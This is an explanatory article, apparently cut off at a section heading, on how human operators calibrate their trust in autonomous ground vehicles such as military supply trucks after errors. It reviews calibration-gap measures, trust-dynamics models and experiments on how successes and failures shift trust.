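# How human operators calibrate trust in autonomous ground vehicles after errors

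## What does it mean to trust an autonomous ground vehicle the right amount?

Autonomous ground vehicles are trucks, cars and robots that steer, brake and choose at least part of their path without a human driver. Armies want them mainly for supply convoys, which take up many soldiers and attract roadside bombs and ambushes. Nieberg (2026) reported in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* that the US Army was testing commercial models at two bases in November 2026. These vehicles still have human operators, meaning anyone who assigns their tasks, supervises them or can take control, whether aboard or at a distance. An operator has to decide how far to rely on the vehicle, and decide again after it makes a mistake. Researchers call matching one's trust to what the machine can do "trust calibration".

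Suppose a self-driving truck is carrying water along a dirt track to a forward position. Its sensors register tall grass on the track as a solid object, and it stops. One of the two soldiers aboard climbs down, sees that it is only grass, and drives the truck through manually. The water arrives twenty minutes late. That evening, the crew must decide whether to let the truck drive itself the next day.

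Autonomous ground vehicles have long had this fault. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) described a vehicle that weaved erratically across an open field because it judged obstacles by their shape and so avoided every clump of grass. Breaking Defense's *Army Wants 70 Self-Driving Supply Trucks By 2020* (2018) still listed stopping for tall grass as a problem, and the off-road software in *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) could not tell high grass from trees or rocks in its hardest simulated test. The crew has therefore learned something true about the truck, though it may not apply to tomorrow's road, which may have no grass. They have learned much less about whether the truck keeps to a route or brakes for a pedestrian.

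### Ways of operating the vehicle, and what goes wrong in each

Bernard Theisen, who heads ground-vehicle robotics at a US Army engineering centre, listed five modes in GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks*: warning lights and buzzers, driver assistance, remote driving, waypoint navigation and leader-follower. The first two keep a person at the wheel throughout. Supervised autonomy belongs with the other three, and is the most independent mode in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remotely operated robots on rough ground by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026). One truck may offer several modes. The Army's leader-follower trucks can also drive independently or under remote control, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

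In remote driving, the operator steers from elsewhere, using cameras and other sensor feeds. The vehicle makes no driving decisions, so a wrong turn or a collision is usually the operator's error. The failure specific to remote driving is a lost or delayed link, which can leave a moving vehicle with nobody driving it. Some remote systems check each command against the vehicle's own sensor data and block those they compute to be dangerous. This safeguard brings back needless stops, because a vehicle that mistakes a bush for a wall will block a command to drive through it. Feng and colleagues note that whether the operator can override the block depends on the design.

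In a leader-follower convoy, driverless trucks follow a lead truck that people drive. The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes one leader with four unmanned followers. In the system that Breaking Defense covered, the lead truck's sensors pick out landmarks such as poles, rocks and trees and transmit their positions, and each follower corrects its course as it passes them. A follower doesn't need to see the leader and could drive the same route a month later. Alberto Lacaze, whose company Robotic Research built the system, told GPS World that followers should stay within one tyre's width of the leader's tracks, for instance because engineers have cleared the road of mines. On such a road, drifting a metre sideways could destroy the truck, though the same error would be harmless in an empty car park. A broken radio link probably matters less than in remote driving, provided the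 landmark data have already arrived.

In waypoint navigation, the vehicle needs no leader because it follows a series of satellite-navigation positions that someone has programmed or recorded by driving the route once. It can follow them exactly and still end up in the wrong place because the ground changes. Theisen gave the example of a building that stood yesterday and blocks the road today. A truck may go astray because of an outdated plan, a jammed satellite signal or a blind spot, and these errors look much alike from outside.

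Supervised autonomy leaves the most to the vehicle. The operator sets the goal and steps in for exceptions. *AnyTraverse* (2025) describes an off-road system of this kind that calls the operator when it has low confidence in the ground ahead or its surroundings are unlike any it has encountered. Such a vehicle can call for help it doesn't need, which is another form of needless stop. It can also fail to call when it should, and the operator may not learn of the problem until the vehicle collides with something. Losing the communication link does no harm until the vehicle needs a response from the operator.

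Even a needless stop can be recognised as needless only in hindsight, because tall grass can hide a ditch. The designers of the 2026 navigation software have yet to handle ditches and holes, from which sensors get little information. Feng and colleagues treat whether ground is passable as a joint judgement by operator and robot. An operator watching a delayed and partial video feed may reject ground that the robot could cross, while the robot may reject ground that an experienced driver knows to be safe. Some of what a crew logs as machine error may therefore be disagreement between operator and robot.

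### Trust, reliance and reliability

The usual definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See (2004). It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Trust matters only when both conditions hold, so a crew watching an empty truck circle a fenced yard has little need to trust it.

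Trust in this sense is a state of the operator's mind, while reliance is what the operator does: letting the truck drive, watching it closely, taking over, or leaving it parked. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that comes before behaviour. Beliefs about the machine ("it stops for grass") shape the attitude ("I do not much trust it"), which shapes an intention ("I will drive by hand tomorrow"). The intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances permit, and often they do not. An operator who trusts the truck may still drive by hand because engaging the autonomy takes more effort than the trip is worth, and one who distrusts it may use it anyway because no driver is free. Workload and confidence in one's own driving also affect the choice.

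A vehicle's reliability is the share of tasks it completes correctly under stated conditions. A crew can learn little from a figure of 95 per cent unless they also know that it applies to driving on dry gravel by day.

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the vehicle's performance warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of it. Their examples come from civilian work. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system took the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

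### The calibration gap

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the vehicle can do in the conditions at hand. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, turned it into arithmetic for a chatbot, and their formula fits a truck just as well:

Δ = H − M

H is an estimate of the human's trust and M is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust is well calibrated if the difference Δ = H − M lies between −τ and +τ, where the tolerance τ (tau) is the largest gap one is willing to ignore. The person overtrusts the system if Δ is above +τ and undertrusts it if Δ is below −τ. Ding and colleagues set τ at 0.08 for hiring tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.06 for legal tasks, because they reason that higher stakes call for a narrower band.

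Suppose an operator's trust in a supply truck stays at 0.80 regardless of the ground, and M is the truck's reliability. Wet ground can greatly affect that reliability. In a long test run reported in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), five of the eight human interventions were due to wheels slipping on wet ground. The figures below are hypothetical, with τ set to 0.08.

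| Ground | Runs | Completed correctly | M | H | Δ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 | Undertrust |
| Mud | 60 | 33 | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.25 | Overtrust |
| Both together | 160 | 128 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | Well calibrated |

On gravel, the operator closely supervises a truck that hardly needs it, but in mud the operator sends the truck out alone when it will fail nearly half the time. The last row is misleading because the operator's trust exactly matches the truck's reliability when averaged over all runs, even though it is wrong on every run. A commander who checked only the overall figures would see nothing to correct.

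Most of the difficulty therefore lies in choosing M, as the chatbot study shows. Ding and colleagues took their starting value, 0.925, from the language model's score on a general knowledge test. Their fifteen participants started with an average trust of 0.658, so the program classed all of them as undertrusting before they had talked to the chatbot. The same mistake could be made with vehicles. In Army Times' 2025 article *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle*, an Army general recalled that evaluations of autonomous driving had at one stage covered only "trails and unimproved road conditions". Anyone who used those results as M for open country would have classed wary soldiers as undertrusting when their wariness may have been justified.

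The tolerance band is also a problem. The legal tasks had the strictest band but produced the fewest alarms, on 64 per cent of steps against 82 per cent for the financial tasks, because the gaps there were smaller. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has validated the comparison between their two scales. A trust score of 0.80 need not mean that the person expects success four times in five. With a truck, researchers can make the two measures more comparable by asking the operator how many of the next ten runs it will finish and then counting how many it does. However, this forecast captures the operator's belief about the truck and leaves out their willingness to be exposed to it.

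Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibration assumes somebody knows what a correct output is and that this standard doesn't change. They accept calibration for well-defined problems but object to using it where goals and possible outcomes are unclear. Much of driving is well defined, since it is clear whether the truck reached the waypoint without hitting anything. Whether it was wise to send supplies down that road that night is not well defined, and a gap score can't settle it.

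### Trust in one function at a time

The crew with the grass problem can trust some of the truck's functions more than others. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how closely a person's trust follows the capabilities of separate functions. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes from one moment or situation to the next. The operator in the table, who trusts the vehicle as much in mud as on gravel, shows very little of it. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who trusts a poor machine almost as much as an excellent one has low resolution.

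A single vehicle can perform some functions much better than others. The leader-follower trucks that Breaking Defense described had an average dead-reckoning error of about ten centimetres after a hundred metres, before any correction from landmarks, which is better than most people could manage. But Lacaze expected humans to remain better for the foreseeable future at judging whether an overhanging branch would brush past or crack the windscreen. A sensible crew would trust such a truck to stay on its path but watch closely how it handles obstacles.

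The same holds for mapping (building a picture of the surroundings) and path planning (choosing a route through them). *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* reports eight interventions, which had at least three causes. Five came from the tyres. Two were mapping failures, caused by small trees outside the camera's view and in the laser scanner's blind spots. One was a planning failure, in which the software smoothed out a series of tight turns that should have taken the robot between trees. An operator who knew only the total might give up on the software, even though new tyres could have prevented more than half of the interventions.

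To trust each function separately, an operator has to know which one failed, but a halted truck looks the same from the cab whatever the cause. Lee and See distinguish information about performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). The crew's twenty-minute delay is performance information. Knowing that the truck judges obstacles by shape is process information, which is more useful because it lets the crew predict that the truck will stop at the next stand of tall grass but not on bare gravel. Lee and See base the idea of trusting functions separately on theory and on research on trust between people, which leaves open how readily soldiers do it in practice. They suggest that an operator may need specific information about each function.

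### Measuring trust

Since trust is an attitude, researchers have to infer it from what people report or do. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust in automation. All the studies took place in laboratories or online, and few recruited experts. The discussion of instruments below applies to soldiers in trucks, but the evidence comes mostly from students and online volunteers.

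Questionnaires are the most common tool for measuring trust, and sixteen of the papers used the same one, the Trust in Automation Scale. Many such scales contain separate items on performance, process and purpose, but most researchers didn't analyse them separately and so lost the kind of detail needed in the grass case. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) used a nine-item scale and warn against comparing its scores across studies, because the setting and the way researchers present the technology both affect the answers. They also reject the assumption that more trust is better, and suggest that a person who answers "I trust it completely" may be overtrusting. If a manufacturer publishes rising trust scores without reliability figures, readers can't tell whether users' trust is well calibrated.

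When researchers ask about trust matters as much as what they ask. Operators give real-time ratings during the task, often after each event and often on a single item. These ratings can capture a drop in trust after a needless stop and its recovery two kilometres later. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that single-item measures are less reliable than validated scales. Researchers defend them as less intrusive, but an operator who must rate the truck after every event may well start looking for faults. Operators give a post-run rating once, after the whole session. This avoids interrupting the task, but it combines the good and bad stretches into one number, so trust that fell and recovered can look the same as trust that never changed. The timing can also change what a study finds about early failures.

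Real-time data can also exaggerate overtrust when the estimate of a system's trustworthiness changes before the operator can see the error. In one session that Ding and colleagues traced step by step, the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness dropped to 0.492 before the participant had seen the faulty answer, and overtrust was recorded as +0.384. Once the participant had read and rated the answer, that figure fell to +0.158. Much of the apparent overtrust came from this delay, and a vehicle study will have the same problem if it logs a sensor fault before the operator can notice it.

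Counting takeovers, the operator's switches from autonomous to manual or remote control, is a way to measure trust without self-report. In the outdoor robot trials in *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (2024), human safety drivers took over about five times per robot per experiment, most often because a robot was about to drive off a kerb that it could not tell from a gentle slope. In rare cases, they took over because a robot was heading underneath a large truck or construction equipment, although it might have fitted. Another robot crossed a steep rut and shut down from the impact. A count of takeovers would include the cautious ones but could miss this shutdown. The count also depends on the driver's instructions, because a driver told to prevent every scrape will take over early, however much they trust the robot.

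The choice to use the vehicle at all is the measure closest to the crew's decision about tomorrow, but, as Lee and See's chain predicts, people may hand work to a machine because they trust it or because they are tired. Benk and Sokol complain that researchers often use the number of times people follow a machine's advice to measure both trust and reliance. In the chatbot study, for example, about 85 per cent of the weight in the "human trust" score, H, came from whether participants accepted the answers, so H largely measured reliance. A few laboratories have tried brain recordings, muscle activity or eye-tracking instead. These give a continuous signal, but its meaning is uncertain. A racing heart, for example, shows stress, which may have nothing to do with trust.

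Measuring calibration is harder still, because it requires measuring both trust and the system's capability. Most of the papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed compared groups, and treated trust as calibrated if people trusted a 90 per cent reliable system more than a 60 per cent reliable one. Both groups could be overtrusting and still produce that result. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability as reliability rose and fell, which gives better scores to people whose trust changes a lot, including those who overreact. Eighteen papers compared what people did with what they ideally should have done. In one of these, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the experimenters could calculate how many images a person should hand to an automated aid. At one level of reliability, handing over 18 counted as overtrust and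 10 as undertrust. For the water truck, somebody would first have to work out the ideal by weighing twenty minutes' delay against a soldier's exposure at the wheel.

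## How does trust change after each success and failure?

Researchers track changes in trust by asking people to rate it after every trial. John Lee and Neville Moray did this in an influential 1992 experiment. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that pump faults began on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

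The drop outlasted the fault. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported that the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials. To capture this, Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model, which predicts each rating partly from the one before. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, write it out as follows:

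Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the trial number, Performance is how well the plant ran, Fault records whether a pump failed, and a(t) is random variation. φ₁ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over. A₁ and A₂ set the immediate effects of performance and faults, while φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and faults still count. If φ₁ is 0.6 and a one-trial fault lowers trust by two points, then, ignoring the φ₃ term, 1.2 points of that loss remain after one trial, 0.72 after two and 0.43 after three, so trust recovers gradually even if the pump works perfectly after the fault.

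Lee and Moray asked participants to rate the plant's predictability and dependability, and their own faith and trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this wording tied the ratings closely to performance. In their own online experiment, 80 people searched a grid alongside software helpers that reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the targets they had found. A time-series model worked better for the group whose helpers changed in capability from trial to trial than for the group whose helpers changed only between long blocks.

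### How much more a failure counts

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) explains the slow rise and steep fall of trust with two feedback loops. The positive loop starts when an automated aid gives correct advice. Trust rises, and the operator puts less effort into checking it. If nothing bad follows, the saved effort encourages the operator to check even less. A failure starts the negative loop, which lowers trust and makes the operator check more. Manzey and colleagues expected the negative loop to be much stronger.

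In one experiment, 88 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. An aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check its diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it. Half of the students worked through a session of four half-hour blocks, in which the aid gave twenty correct diagnoses and then a wrong one at the end. For half of this group, the aid also gave a wrong diagnosis at the start.

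The students who started with a failure lost trust sharply, and the loss was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Their ratings recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other students' ratings. Manzey and colleagues concluded that it took about twenty successes to make up for one early failure. That number is approximate, because the students rated their trust only between blocks, and the last rating before the second failure came after about fifteen correct diagnoses. The second failure lowered trust again, though by less than the first.

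Checking did not return to its old level as trust recovered. Over the whole session, students who had experienced the early failure looked at 97.4 per cent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, against 92.0 per cent for the others. This extra checking probably helped them catch the wrong diagnosis at the end. Across all 88 students, including those who worked for only one block, two of the 44 who had experienced an earlier failure accepted that diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Measuring only trust would therefore have missed the failure's lasting effect on behaviour.

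Failures may have had a large effect in these two experiments partly because they were rare and therefore surprising. Yang and colleagues therefore used aids that failed much more often. Their 75 participants, whose average age was 23, looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each and then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended one of the two. Participants made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it failed.

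| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

The other two combinations, in which people ended up disagreeing with an aid that had agreed with their first answer, were too rare to analyse. A success raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, while a failure lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, roughly three times as much. This difference, called negativity bias, held even though the least reliable aid failed in 12 of its 40 trials.

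Reliability had no significant effect on the size of a single change in trust, but it did affect the final level. After the last trial, average trust was 56.6 for the 70 per cent reliable aid, 73.8 for the 80 per cent aid and 81.6 for the 90 per cent aid. Yang and colleagues say these differences accumulated because a less reliable aid produces more of the large drops in trust.

### The final outcome and the person's own ability

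The changes in the table also depend on more than whether the aid was right. When the aid gave bad advice to people whose first answer had been correct, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, meaning that people judge a decision by how things turned out. However, the people who ended up wrong had also switched from a correct answer on the aid's advice, while the others had kept theirs. The larger drop may therefore reflect having been misled as well as the bad result.

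Good outcomes did not have a matching effect. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person took it and by 1.6 when they stuck to their own wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The researchers suggest that self-serving bias may explain this, because people rescued from their own mistake may give the aid less credit than it deserves.

People also compared the aid with themselves. After correct advice, trust rose by 1.9 points among those who had first answered wrongly and then accepted the advice, but by only 1.2 among those who already had the right answer. After bad advice, trust fell by 5.0 points among people who had first been right and by 4.2 among those who had also been wrong, though the evidence for this second difference is weak (p = 0.07). The pattern agrees with the later pasteurisation experiments in Lee, where it took both trust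 and self-confidence to explain when operators used the automatic controllers. With an allowance for individual preferences, the two accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in use.

If these results carry over to vehicles, the water's arrival should reduce the loss of trust among the crew whose truck stopped for tall grass. But the soldier who climbed down could tell at once that it was only grass, and operators may lose more trust in a machine that fails at something they find easy. A crew should gain more trust in a truck that drives correctly through fog, where they can't see, than in one that follows an empty road.

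### Trust as a running tally

A model that changes trust by a fixed amount after each success or failure can't describe a long run of trials. If each success added 1.5 points and each failure subtracted 4.3, trust in a 90 per cent reliable aid would rise by about 37 points over 40 trials, and anyone who started above 63 would exceed the maximum score. The time-series model has the same weakness. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) avoids it with a model based on the Beta distribution, a probability curve that covers only values between 0 and 1.

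The model has two running totals for each person, α (alpha) for good experience with the robot and β (beta) for bad. It works in four steps:

1. The person starts with totals α₀ and β₀, which represent the expectations they bring to the first task.
2. After a success, α grows by the weight w_s and β stays the same.
3. After a failure, β grows by the weight w_f and α stays the same.
4. The predicted trust rating is the mean of the Beta distribution, α / (α + β).

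Suppose an operator starts with α = 100 and β = 50, which gives a trust of 0.67. Let w_s be 20 and w_f be 50, the values Guo and Yang chose to illustrate the model. If the first run succeeds, trust rises to 120/170, or 0.71. If it fails, trust falls to 100/200, or 0.50. After nine successes and one failure in any order, α is 280, β is 100 and trust is 0.74. Another failure then lowers trust to 280/430, or 0.65. This drop of 0.09 is smaller than the 0.17 drop from a failure on the first run, because each outcome changes trust less as α and β grow.

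In the model, a failure can also lower trust more than a success raises it even when a person gives both the same weight. For a person with α = 80 and β = 20, trust is 0.80. If both weights are 20, a success raises trust by 3 points and a failure lowers it by 13, because trust has far more room to fall than to rise. Equal weights produce larger drops than gains whenever trust is above 0.50. Some of the negativity bias in the experiments may therefore arise because most people start out fairly trusting.

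The fitted weights give mixed evidence on whether people also give failures more weight than successes. Most people in the data that Guo and Yang used had a larger weight for failures. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the same model to 130 people working with a threat detector that was only 62 to 70 per cent reliable. In the largest group, 91 people, the average weight was higher for a success (2.21) than for a failure (1.88). Someone with that group's average values would still lose about 0.33 points of trust at the first failure and gain only about 0.22 at the first success, because they would start with trust of 0.64. The evidence that failures change trust more than successes do is therefore stronger than the evidence that people overweight failures.

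### What the long-run value means

If a robot has a constant reliability r, a share r of its tasks adds w_s to α and the remaining share, 1 − r, adds w_f to β. Over many tasks, these additions swamp the starting totals, and predicted trust approaches

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

With 90 per cent reliability and the illustrative weights of 20 and 50, this is 18 / (18 + 5), or about 0.78. With equal weights, it equals r. The table compares these values with the average final ratings from the picture experiment, divided by 100. Forty trials may be too few for trust to have settled, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

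| Reliability | Long-run trust, equal weights | Long-run trust, weights 20 and 50 | Final ratings in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

A rating of 0.78 would mean permanent undertrust only if it could be read as an expected success rate, and the experiments give good reasons to doubt that it can. If it could, the calibration gap would be 0.78 − 0.90 = −0.12, which is outside a tolerance of 0.08, and further experience would not close it.

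Trust ratings do not seem to be estimates of how often an aid is right. The scale in the picture experiment ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely" and did not mention accuracy. The same participants also filled in two standard trust questionnaires at the end. Those who had used the 80 per cent aid gave it 73.8 on the sliding scale but only 54.1 and 55.9 on the questionnaires. If these scores were estimates of the aid's success rate, the participants would have given at least two different estimates within a few minutes. In the drone experiment behind the Beta model, participants also rated their trust separately from the drones' reliability.

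A low rating may also reflect the stakes. An operator can know that a truck completes nine runs in ten and still be reluctant to depend on it, because the tenth run could leave a platoon without water. The operator would then be giving failures more weight because of their consequences, without misjudging how often they happen.

### People who do not fit the average

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. Participants kept four drones on course with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, using alerts that were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. For each person, the researchers estimated typical starting values and weights from the other 38. They adjusted these using the person's trust ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, and predicted the person's remaining ratings.

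Guo and Yang's model had an average prediction error of 0.072, or about 7 points out of 100. A version of Lee and Moray's time-series model had an error of 0.101, and Optimo, an earlier model by Xu and Dudek, had 0.139. The comparison put Optimo at some disadvantage because it normally also uses people's interventions to infer their trust, and Guo and Yang removed that information so that all three models relied on the drones' performance. They also didn't compare the models with the much simpler forecast that trust will stay where the person last reported it. That forecast might have done well, since most people's ratings settled down early. More frequent reports made Guo and Yang's model more accurate, with an error of 0.059 when people reported their trust every two trials and 0.085 when they reported it every 25.

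The average error hides large differences between people, whom the researchers sorted into three types. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers", named after the statistical rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, followed the model closely, rising and falling with the drones' performance before stabilising. "Oscillators'" ratings swung widely throughout. "Disbelievers" gave very low ratings whatever the drones did, and four of the 39 participants almost never gave any other kind. The researchers sorted people using only their average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and the model's prediction error. An oscillator is therefore, almost by definition, someone whose trust the model fails to predict, and the label doesn't explain why it fails.

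Chung and Yang found the same three types among their 130 participants: 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. The disbelievers checked the detector's advice themselves on 78 per cent of trials, against 51 per cent for the Bayesian group. The extra checking did not significantly improve their ability to spot threats, and they did worse on the steering task, averaging 562 points out of 1,000 against 695. They had also expected less of automation before they began. A decision tree based on seven personal characteristics identified people's types with 70 per cent accuracy, but guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker would have been about as accurate, because 70 per cent of the participants were.

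A different method gave a different estimate of how common negativity bias is. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. Participants reported whenever their trust went up or down, and the researchers counted each report as a change of five percentage points. They classed 32.6 per cent of participants as quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, about 8 per cent as the reverse, and 59.2 per cent as roughly symmetric.

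These figures don't show that two thirds of people are free of the bias, because Williams and colleagues sorted participants by how much of their earlier trust persisted when the robots were doing badly and when they were doing well. Even in the "symmetric" group, the fitted response to poor performance was nearly three times the response to good performance. Because trust reports moved in fixed five-point steps, participants could show a stronger reaction only by reporting more often. Still, the study is a reason not to apply one average curve to every operator. For a supply unit, a few soldiers who never come to trust the truck may matter more than the platoon's average trust.

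### From simulated drones to ground robots

The Beta model assumes that the robot's reliability stays constant, which is rarely true of a vehicle that moves between gravel and mud. With the earlier example's starting totals of 100 and 50 and weights of 20 and 50, the operator's predicted trust is 0.78 after the truck completes 90 of 100 runs on gravel. If the route then turns to mud and the truck completes only 11 of the next 20 runs, predicted trust falls to 0.68. It would eventually approach 0.33 if the mud lasted and the truck kept completing runs at that rate. An operator who sees the mud might adjust at once, but the model adds runs from all conditions to the same totals.

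In the model, every task also counts as either a success or a failure, however serious the failure, and the operator learns the result immediately. Participants had 100 trials in about an hour, whereas a convoy crew may see one or two runs a day. The drones also kept sending alerts whether or not participants trusted them, but a crew that distrusts its truck can leave it parked and learn nothing more about it.

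Evidence from ground robots supports the direction of the changes. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people work with a real four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot delivered building materials in one task, and in the other it inspected a storage area and reported how many bricks were left. Successes reliably raised trust and failures lowered it sharply. The size of these changes can't be compared directly with those in the picture experiment, because participants answered a 14-item questionnaire instead of moving a single slider.

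In civilian automated driving, *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) found that takeovers and malfunctions lowered trust only until the car had driven on for a while without errors. This fits the slow recovery in the pasteurisation plant and the space capsule, though none of these studies shows how long recovery would take for a crew that depends on its vehicle for weeks.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a trust model for ground delivery. Participants could let a robot deliver on its own or control it manually while handling a second task, a choice the drone experiment did not offer. The study used a hidden Markov model, which treats trust as an unobserved state that changes from one delivery to the next and infers it from participants' behavior. The inferred trust tracked participants' own ratings, and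 they were more likely to let the robot drive itself when their trust was high.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the Beta model on a ground robot. Naderi and colleagues recorded too few events per person to estimate separate weights for success and failure. Estimating those weights for a supply truck would require the same operators to rate their trust after each of dozens of runs, and a record of the terrain and what went wrong on each run.

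## Do early failures cost more trust than late ones?

Researchers disagree about whether an early failure reduces operators' trust more than a late one. Some report signs of a primacy effect, in which the first events have extra influence on people's judgement. Others report a recency effect, in which the last events do. Both terms come from memory research, which found that people who study a list tend to remember the last items best, the first items next best and the middle items worst.

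### Driving a robot that fails early, midway or late

The experiments closest to operating a ground vehicle used a real robot on a slalom course. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) kept participants busy enough to need the robot's autonomy. According to *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013), participants had to finish the course quickly, pass each gate on the correct side and avoid obstacles while doing secondary tasks. They could let the robot drive itself or drive it in a shared mode with some protection against collisions. The experimenters made the autonomous mode turn the wrong way at set points, so that its reliability dropped early, midway or late in a run.

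Desai and colleagues found that these drops affected participants' trust and when and how often they changed modes. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the data. Their counts add up to 125 mode changes in runs with an early drop, 181 with a midway drop and 94 with a late one. Participants could switch into autonomy as well as out of it, so these totals don't measure lost trust directly.

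An audio message warned participants after each wrong turn. When the robot's reliability dropped early, they let more warnings pass before changing modes and took longer to leave autonomous mode after the most recent one. Kaniarasu and colleagues concluded that people are slower to recognise a drop near the start, perhaps because they don't yet know how the robot normally behaves. The evidence is limited, since only 39 of the 400 mode changes followed a warning and the researchers excluded some of those. They also cite an earlier analysis of the same experiment that seems to conflict with this conclusion, because people took twice as long to leave autonomous mode after midway drops as after early ones.

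In the 2012 experiment, participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each run. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, also asked about trust during the run. Trust fell steeply when reliability dropped and rose slowly once the robot performed well again. The post-run ratings did not show the trust that participants had lost after early drops in reliability. In the presentation *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco, one of the researchers, describes early drops as affecting real-time trust "differently" from middle or late ones, which leaves open whether early drops reduce trust more overall.

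### A first failure in a simulated evacuation

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) studied whether people would use a robot again after it failed once. Online participants had to find the exit of a simulated building twice, and before each attempt they chose whether to have a robot guide them. Some robots went straight to the exit. Others wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

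In one experiment, 129 people took part in a simulated emergency and "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The researchers analysed the 90 who accepted a robot's help in the first round. After a success, 29 of 30 chose the robot again, but after a failure only 31 of 60 did. Self-reported trust fell by 53 per cent after a failure.

The other experiment motivated its 106 participants with up to a dollar for a quick exit instead of with survival. Trust again fell by 53 per cent after a failure, but 42 of 60 people still chose the robot for the second round, compared with 25 of 30 after a success. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Some people who chose the robot again after it failed were curious, while others thought its help was better than none.

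A first failure can therefore halve later use when people feel that a lot is at stake. But neither experiment shows that an early failure is worse than a late one, because nobody experienced only a late failure. There were only two rounds, so when participants made their second choice, a first-round failure was also the robot's most recent behavior, and primacy and recency predict the same result. Participants also couldn't take control of the robot, and Robinette and colleagues distinguish an evacuee's trust from an operator's. Simulation may also have affected the results, since people in a separate experiment in a real building followed a robot that had already behaved erratically.

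### Severe errors at the start

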